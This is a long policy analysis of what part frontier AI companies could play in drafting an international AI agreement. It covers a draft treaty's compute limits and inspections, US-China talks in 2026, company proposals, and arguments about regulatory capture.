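# Roles frontier AI developers could play in drafting an international AI agreement

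## What an AI agreement would contain and who would write it

An international AI agreement is a written commitment between states on the development of AI. It may be a treaty, which is legally binding, or something looser, such as a joint statement by two presidents. As far as public reports show, no governments were negotiating the text of a treaty on the most advanced AI in early December 2026. The United States and China had agreed to talk about the technology and to warn each other of serious incidents, and private groups had published draft treaties.

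Governments would sign such an agreement, but the work it would govern is done mostly inside companies. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. States have not agreed on a definition of a frontier developer, and whoever writes one will decide which firms have duties under the agreement.

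A developer trains a model by running a very large calculation on specialized chips, often for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, so 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations. The measure appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

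Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. AI inspectors would have to find out what a building full of chips has been calculating, which is much harder than counting missiles, as arms inspectors can. Inspections could also leak a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid for the training, so a company could lose its main product through a leak.

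### The clauses of one published draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a fair idea of the clauses an international AI agreement needs. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build artificial superintelligence, so its terms are severe. Member states would ban superintelligence and, as a last resort, could sabotage or destroy the chips of anyone who tried to build it. The drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. A government that wanted milder limits would change most of those numbers but would still need nearly every kind of clause in the draft.

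Definitions come near the start because the later articles depend on them. The drafters define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't measure that, so the drafters presume that any unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. They also class any further training of a model that predates the treaty as "post-training", which has a lower limit than training from scratch. This definition would therefore limit how far a company may improve a product it already sells.

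Under Article IV, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to be declared in advance to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency. Anyone could train freely below 10^22.

A declaration would include all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though the agency could extend that period repeatedly. States would separately register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, with locations and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days.

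The registration rule makes it harder to break the main ban than the post-training limit. The drafters put one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At that theoretical speed, sixteen H100s, the most that can go unregistered, would need about two years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, or in six months at 40 percent of the theoretical speed. A drafter who wanted to close that gap would need to know how fast such clusters run in practice, and developers already have that kind of figure.

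The *If Anyone Builds It* draft combines continuous monitoring at registered clusters with "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. A majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council would have to approve each challenge. The host state would then have 24 hours to give site access to inspectors accepted by both it and the accusing state. No state would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

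Confidentiality clauses would require the agency to protect commercial and state secrets and to share details of a declared training run only if it found a violation. However, the agency's head could release detailed information from model tests, even to the public, if they judged that this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Contracts that forbid employees to report violations would be void.

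Exemptions would need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, which is ten votes if all 15 members take part. The drafters suggest safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. An exempted activity could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, which would be very valuable to any company doing that kind of work.

Under the amendment rules, changing the purpose of an article would require the consent of every member state, but changing a number would not. The head of the agency could alter the compute thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. That change would hold for 30 days, after which it would need the Executive Council's approval, by majority vote if the Council could not reach consensus.

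The training, chip and inspection articles all place their duties on states, and each state must control the companies within its borders. Companies have only peripheral roles in the text. The operator of a chip cluster may have to declare its workloads, the owner of a model may grant other states access to it, and an organization may ask the agency to clarify the limits of permitted research.

### The stages of drafting

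A company cannot sign or ratify a treaty, but it can influence the treaty's contents at nearly every stage, in different ways and more or less publicly.

| Stage | What governments do | Where a company can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Decide to negotiate, on what subject and in which forum | Lobbying its own government; publishing proposals, for instance for an international body |
| Technical preparation | Work out with experts what inspectors could measure | Answering questions, lending staff, hosting a trial inspection, joining a technical panel |
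| First text | A delegation, a chair or a secretariat writes a draft | Offering model clauses; commenting on drafts that officials share |
| Negotiation | Delegations bargain over the wording | Advising a national delegation or joining it; attending as an observer where the rules allow |
| Signature | Authorized representatives sign | No legal role; a company may make a parallel promise of its own |
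| Ratification | Each state confirms its consent under its own constitution and passes any laws it needs | Lobbying legislators; testifying at hearings |
| Later amendment | Members and the treaty's agency revise numbers, annexes and occasionally articles | Supplying data; asking for clarifications and exemptions |

A trial inspection is a rehearsal of an inspection procedure at a volunteer's site before negotiators write it into an agreement. A technical panel is a group of experts who advise on facts and leave the decisions to governments.

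Technical preparation is probably where a company can have the most influence while being least visible. By the time delegations argue over a threshold, someone has already narrowed their options by telling them which quantities an inspector can measure and at what cost. A first draft has a similar effect because later bargaining tends to start from its wording. Anyone can write a draft, as Yudkowsky and Soares's project did, but it becomes a negotiating text only when governments take it up.

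Ratification is more public, and in the United States it requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the incoming Senate and Republicans 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). With everyone voting, a treaty would need at least eleven Republicans even if every Democrat supported it, and a company opposed to the text could block it by winning over 34 senators. A non-binding agreement avoids ratification, which makes it quicker but also removes the hearings at which legislators could ask who had supplied the numbers.

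Companies could still contribute after the treaty is in force. The *If Anyone Builds It* annotations point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, left the details of inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also mention that the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation. AI changes so much in nine years that an agreement would almost have to leave its numbers open to revision, and the drafters would have new questions for developers at each revision.

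### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed at the Beijing summit in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion.

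Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage on AI quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, not for the superhuman systems that the draft treaty would ban.) The fact sheet does not define an incident, which is the first thing a treaty would need to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

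In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Much of that testing takes place inside AI companies, so American officials would presumably have to ask them about it.

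The Shenzhen meeting, on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, added little in writing. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account summarized in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for lasting human control.

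American officials made larger claims afterwards. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Without a written text, it is hard to call it an agreement in the sense used here.

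It is unclear whether the September arrangements are working. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on the South China Morning Post. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

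The next occasion is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December (*US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026). AI innovation is one of its three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. A mandate for a treaty looks unlikely, since *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that American officials planned to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

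Trump has refused to slow AI development. In September he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has also claimed that Beijing, like him, wants to leave AI exactly where it is. China's position is less explicit. The Free Press Journal attributed open refusals to slow down to "Chinese leaders", but the speakers were senior scholars and advisers at a forum in Hong Kong. One of them, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, called development "paramount". Another, Gong Ke, objected to letting powerful figures with vested interests set the pace, but he wanted the incident channel to work and urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

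It is hard to establish what part developers have played in the US-China talks. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules, in a session separate from those talks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the alert system Amodei requested resembled the one Bessent had proposed. But Bessent made his proposal three days before Amodei spoke, so the speech cannot have been its source. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the May and September summits, according to The Straits Times, but Nvidia was there as a chipmaker and is not one of the frontier developers discussed here. None of these accounts places a frontier developer in the US-China talks, but that is weak evidence that developers had no part, since an official can take a company's advice without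 telling a reporter.

There are three main views of what developers should do if governments begin drafting an agreement. Some people would give developers a large role because they have the technical knowledge and would have to carry out the rules. Others would exclude them because they stand to gain or lose from the wording. Under a middle view, developers would answer technical questions, outsiders would check the answers, and governments alone would decide what goes into the text.

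## The case for giving developers a large part

The best-known supporters of a large role for developers are the heads of three of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They want companies to work out standards that governments could later adopt, but they do not claim a right to decide. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that, because passing laws takes time, AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to the line printed above an article by Altman, reproduced in Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards*, labs develop the technology "but citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

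### The argument

Applied to an international agreement, the case runs like this:

1. Workable rules depend on facts that only developers have.
2. The technology changes faster than negotiators can learn about it.
3. The people who have to carry out a rule can tell whether it will work.
4. Companies that helped to write a rule are likelier to comply with it.

Governments should therefore bring developers into the drafting from the start, and not merely call them as witnesses once a text exists.

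Amodei made versions of the first three claims in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He was writing mostly about American law, but the difficulties he describes would probably be worse in a negotiation among many states, most of which have no frontier developer of their own to consult.

Amodei, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, so their rules can burden companies without achieving much. A paper from the hardware engineering firm Amodo offers a more concrete example. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes equipment that would let rival countries check each other's AI work. Such equipment might confirm that certain chips are running finished models and not training new ones, that the model on those chips is the one that passed safety tests, or that a training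 run uses the agreed code and data. Some tools can check only one of these claims, so an engineer who guesses wrong about what an agreement will require could build the wrong tool. Amodo therefore wants guidance from both governments and companies on which claims matter most. This suggests that developers' knowledge would be useful, but it doesn't show that only developers have it.

The claim about speed is easier to support. Amodei notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. Anthropic's advice has changed almost as quickly. In 2025 it supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and by the end of November he wanted a compulsory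 wait before a company could use a new model to improve the next one. Negotiators who had followed his June essay would have produced a text without the waiting period. Outsiders fall behind quickly, but a developer's advice also goes out of date quickly, so the pace of change is as good an argument for frequent revision as for involving developers.

Anthropic has direct experience of how rules work in practice from following its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for deciding what safeguards its models need. Amodei says that if the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter are very likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The figure seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. Still, few officials have tried to run a frontier developer under such a list,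 and a company can correct its own policy far more easily than states can amend a treaty.

The waiting period is a good test of this claim. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei proposes a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year and a 60-day wait about six. Whether that would slow anyone down depends on how long companies already take between generations and how much they use each model to build the next, which developers know and negotiators mostly don't. Anthropic is also trying the rule on itself, though with a wait of only 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. The trial should reveal some practical problems, but it can't show whether a company could tolerate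 a wait four to six times as long.

The idea that helping to write an agreement makes companies comply with it has the weakest support. Amodei's "Race to the Top" comes closest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is evidence that companies copy each other to compete for staff, not that they obey rules because they helped write them.

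There is also some evidence against giving developers a large part. Anthropic helped pass SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure, but the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company wrote one safety framework to satisfy that law and kept another "for real". He also thinks that developers have not fully honored their promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, a company can help write a rule and then follow its wording more than its purpose.

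### What the companies have proposed

The proposals differ in how they treat China and in what role they leave for companies. A company could advise, set standards, let others try out rules and inspections on it, or sign the agreement.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | China's place | The companies' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI: a US-led global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Member | Adviser; government researchers would test its models |
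| 17 June | Amodei and Hassabis: a US-led coalition on rules and standards | Outside, at least for trade in chips | Adviser; supplier of controlled access to models |
| 17 June and 1 July | Altman: an international forum for standards, which in July he wanted the US to lead | Unclear | Participant under the forum's rules; supplier of models |
| 14 July | Hassabis: an American standards body that industry pays for | None in the body itself | Funder and probably standard-setter |
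| 9 September | OpenAI: industry standards now, compatible international ones later | Not mentioned | Standard-setter, then advocate |
| 12 September | Amodei: three steps towards slower progress | Governments would negotiate with it | Test site and standard-setter; no stated part in talks with China |
| 30 November | Amodei: five principles for legislation | Outside the scope of a US law | Regulated company; test site by its own choice |

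In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), published six months before the first of these proposals, OpenAI recommended giving companies more of the work. It wanted frontier labs to agree among themselves on safety principles, and compared the process to the development of building codes and fire standards. It thought superintelligence would probably also require working closely with the agencies of several countries.

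In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body with China as a member. He spoke hours before Trump and Xi began their Beijing summit, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane suggested forming the body by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. Those institutes are government bodies, so officials would set the tests. OpenAI also wanted the United States to require government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models, which would let the researchers evaluate them in a classified setting.

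The June proposals came at a closed-door lunch for G7 leaders in Évian-les-Bains, France. Most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous sources and an OpenAI press briefing. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that the executives wanted to exclude China from the coalition. But ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* tied the exclusion to Amodei's proposed framework for trade in chips and critical components. Quartz (2026) likewise listed coordinated limits on chip exports to China among his priorities. Altman separately proposed a forum that would set standards for testing and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations". The reports are therefore better evidence that Amodei wanted China excluded from his chip plan than that all three men wanted it excluded from everything they proposed. The lunch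 produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

Altman developed his version in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as wanting the forum to be "a governance mechanism over the labs". Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would take part, and "others" leaves room for companies. The forum would make AI available to the "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This comes closer than any of the other proposals to making a company a signatory. States that followed the rules would be rewarded with access to the products of companies such as OpenAI, so the forum would regulate OpenAI and could also bring it customers.

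Hassabis would give the industry the largest formal role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund a similar body, which would begin with voluntary reviews of models before release and might later control access to the market. In June, Amodei preferred a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. An international agreement might well borrow its tests from whichever body came first. A government agency would have to answer for those tests to elected politicians more directly than a company-funded body would.

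OpenAI's September commitments come closest to describing how a company standard could end up in an international text. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would immediately begin developing standards with other frontier labs, "with or without government support". The first would cover monitoring models for behavior that violates human intent. He hoped that OpenAI's own framework for reporting incidents would inform federal policy, and said that industry standards would eventually have to extend across borders. OpenAI would also argue abroad for compatible ways to measure capabilities and to decide when development should slow or stop. Lehane insisted that industry standards would complement binding law. Even so, diplomats could end up starting from definitions that the labs had already written and built their systems around.

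That same week, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to their systems and staff. Second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust or other laws stood in the way. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei gives companies a great deal to do in the first two steps but assigns them nothing in the third, the one that could produce a treaty with China.

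Developers might be hard to keep out of the drafting. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei described four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he cited the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as a model. The newspaper objects that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where it is answering customers' questions. If so, negotiators would need developers, or someone inside their buildings, to tell them what there is to measure before they could write a speed limit.

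The five November principles concern US legislation. They would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. According to Mynavi News, authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short of those standards. Amodei also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Anthropic published a separate draft bill in June.

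Alongside the principles, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough. The delay is a real sacrifice, though Anthropic chose its length and will decide for itself when to end it.

Foreign governments may not see any of this as neutral technical advice. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but also wants tight controls on the chips it can buy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the September essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global Al governance system". Beijing could view a clause drafted by an American company with the same suspicion, even if the clause were technically sound.

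### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, between Altman's article and Amodei's first pacing essay, people who work at the developers made their own request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Amodei's summary, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. Amodei later used the letter's title for his plan and linked the phrase to a website of the same name.

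According to Amodo's summary, the letter asked for public support for the tools that an agreement would need but, unlike the executives' proposals, did not specify a forum, its members or a seat for the signatories' employers. This makes the request harder to dismiss as corporate lobbying, and a government could grant it without giving any company a part in the drafting. But the signatories were senior people in the same industry, and they may share their employers' views about which tools are worth having. The letter is stronger evidence that insiders think governments lack the means to slow AI down than it is for letting insiders write the rules for doing so.

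### Help as a bid for influence

The obvious objection is that a company offering to help with the rules is also asking for influence over them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios adds that the largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

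Lehane replies that frontier labs largely set their own rules today, so public standards and independent checks would take power from them. He wants the obligations to fall only on the few well-resourced labs that build the most capable systems. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the companies they govern. But he has asked for the government to be able to block his products, and thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He is also open about wanting influence, and says the Race to the Top works better for a company that is ahead.

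This answers the charge that the companies want to escape regulation, but it does not settle who should write the details. A company can sincerely accept strict rules and still prefer the version that suits its own products. For example, Lehane's promise to spare startups depends on how the frontier is defined, and OpenAI has an interest in that definition.

An analysis of the G7 offer from Brookings, an American think tank, suggests a compromise in which the companies' help is accepted on the condition that the result is binding. It cites international finance, one of Altman's own models. Countries that ignored the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, faced blacklisting, and national regulators enforced the Basel Committee's capital requirements for banks. Similar enforcement would deal with AI companies that ignored the rules, but it would also make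 the exact wording matter more to the companies that had helped to write it.

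## The case for keeping developers out of the drafting

Small choices of wording in an enforceable agreement could be worth a great deal of money to the companies it covers. Some critics conclude that developers should have no part in the drafting. In the strict form of this view, developers would not sit on national delegations, offer model clauses or see any draft before the public did.

Critics disagree about what would go wrong if developers helped draft the agreement. Some expect developers to weaken the rules. Others expect them to ask for strict rules that only established companies could afford to follow. Stricter rules would reassure the first group and worry the second. Keeping developers out is appealing partly because a government could do it without first deciding which group is right.

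To compare the arguments, suppose a treaty bars companies from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a license from an international agency. To get the license, a company must pass outside tests, protect its model weights from theft and give inspectors a permanent office on its premises.

### Why some critics expect weak rules

Staying at the frontier is so expensive that a developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. If it gave up a profitable model for the public good, they could move their money and computing power to a less careful rival. On this argument, the founders' intentions hardly matter, because the company could not act on them for long without losing its backers. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's main supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and his staff, and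 he was back in charge within days.

The argument also applies to the people who write a developer's policy proposals. A company is unlikely to keep funding a department whose ideas reduce its profits, so even honest staff may hold back suggestions their employer would dislike. A developer might therefore praise the license in public while asking for weaker terms, such as letting its own tests count as the outside tests or having one license cover every later version of a model.

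Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result. The American aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing's engineers to certify the plane, much as an AI agency might rely on a developer.

A regulator in that position can go wrong even if every answer it gets is true, because the company chooses which facts to offer. Suppose a developer expects its next model to need 8 × 10^25 FLOP and advises negotiators to set the threshold at 10^26, citing tests that found little danger below that level. The tests may be sound, but negotiators can't tell whether the company would have found equally good reasons for 5 × 10^25 if its plans had been different. An article on the site of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes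 lawmakers who lack expertise and so turn to the firms they want to regulate. It credits the institute's Adam Thierer with observing that incumbents often write AI regulation.

Rivalry with China gives companies another argument for light rules. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) calls the rivalry a shield against efforts to limit the industry's power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to press for a larger Pentagon AI budget and won lucrative government contracts. Neither company was a frontier developer, so this is stronger evidence that the argument helps win contracts than that developers would use it to weaken a treaty. However, House Speaker Mike Johnson has used the argument to oppose a moratorium. He said in September that the United States would lose its edge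 over China under one and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

The claim that profit overrides everything else is probably too strong. Alberto points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any, and that he can care about other things while having investors to satisfy. Caution can also be good for business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown, and the analyst Carolina Milanesi said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that investors were being asked to pay for "safety credibility". If she is right, a developer could have a commercial reason to support strict rules. That would answer the charge that it wants weak rules, but the other critics fear that developers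 will back strict rules for commercial gain.

### Why others expect strict rules that suit incumbents

The economist George Stigler (1971) gave the classic account of why a company might want regulation. The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidize, and an industry can use those powers against newcomers or competing products. Stigler accepted that governments sometimes force regulation on an unwilling industry, but he argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, although people now closely associate it with him.

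According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain how a few companies can beat millions of customers. A small group finds it easier to organize. Suppose a license required by the treaty kept out competitors and so raised the price of AI services by $5 a year for 300 million users. If three incumbents shared the resulting $1.5 billion equally, each would gain $500 million a year. Each company could afford many lawyers to work on the treaty, while a user losing $5 would have no reason to read it.

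It is unclear whether companies would find a treaty easier to capture than a national law. They would have to win over several governments, including some with no frontier developer to protect and at least one, China's, that would resist any advantage for American firms. But diplomats often bargain in private, and large companies are more likely than small companies or consumer groups to know what is being negotiated.

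In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a more specific strategy, called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if it gains more from its competitors' difficulties than it spends on complying. Suppose the license costs every applicant $100 million a year in testing, security and staff time. That is 0.2 percent of sales for an incumbent that sells $50 billion a year, and 20 percent for a newcomer that sells $500 million. If the incumbent keeps half of any extra sales as profit, it breaks even by gaining $200 million a year in sales that discouraged rivals would otherwise have made, or 0.4 percent of its current sales.

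Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in the same year why such rules find political support. His example was the American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. With the license, people who fear that AI could kill everyone would be the Baptists, and incumbents would be the bootleggers. A single company could be both if its chief executive sincerely holds that fear and its sales department welcomes the license.

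Yandle's theory doesn't imply that the rule is bad. Sunday closing might have been good for a town even if bootleggers profited from it. The theory is more useful for finding details the two groups would disagree on. For example, an incumbent might want the license to exempt models already in use, while someone worried about extinction would want those models tested first.

Stigler's theory is also less certain than his wording suggests. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. Rules that favor large companies can still be worth having. The United States requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. Large companies can bear the high cost more easily than small ones, but the requirement may well benefit patients overall. Excluding developers from the drafting also wouldn't remove large companies' advantage,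 because the $100 million would weigh far more heavily on the newcomer even if independent officials wrote the license without speaking to a single developer.

### Smaller rivals and open models

Aidan Gomez is the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the leading laboratories. Cohere published his *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* a day after Amodei's September essay, in reply to it. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to what he calls a cartel, in which a few dominant companies write them for everyone else and also decide how fast the technology advances.

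Gomez's main precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings would count under its rules, but it didn't publish criteria for how others could qualify, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies whose bonds these firms rated paid their fees, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites European carmakers, who lobbied for an exemption from competition law in the 1980s, arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical.

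The rating agencies assessed other companies' products, so they resemble the outside testers in the licensing clause more than the developers. They are still a good warning, because the rating system was both closed to newcomers and lenient towards paying customers. An AI agency that approved only a few testers and let developers pay them could repeat both mistakes.

According to Infocom, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been developing a safety framework together for several weeks, but he gave no details of its contents. A smaller company would have reason to worry if negotiators later took that framework as their starting point.

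Gomez has commercial interests of his own. Cohere looks for partners among "middle power" countries and has agreed to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined business at around $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). Governments that worry about depending on Silicon Valley are natural customers for Cohere. Gomez also told Axios (2023) that companies selling AI to businesses, as Cohere does, need different rules from those serving consumers. And he doesn't ask for developers to be excluded completely. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report his view that the public and governments should find the solutions in consultation with industry.

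Supporters of open models have a more direct complaint. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can run or alter it. The imagined license would require developers to guard their weights against theft, which would ban open models above 10^26 FLOP without mentioning them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to the BBC, as cited in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

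Incumbents have something to gain from such a ban. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both free to download, came close to the American frontier and cost much less to run. But there is also a safety reason for the ban, since nobody can recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. Negotiators would have to judge how serious that danger is separately from whether incumbents would profit.

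### The Chinese objection

Chinese critics apply the same argument to countries. Both models that JPMorgan named are Chinese. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, added that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people see its technology as decisive for national security. His comments also appear in People's Daily Online.

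Some of the strongest evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Amodei wrote that such measures, if executed well, would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy paper from May with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and dominates the writing of AI rules.

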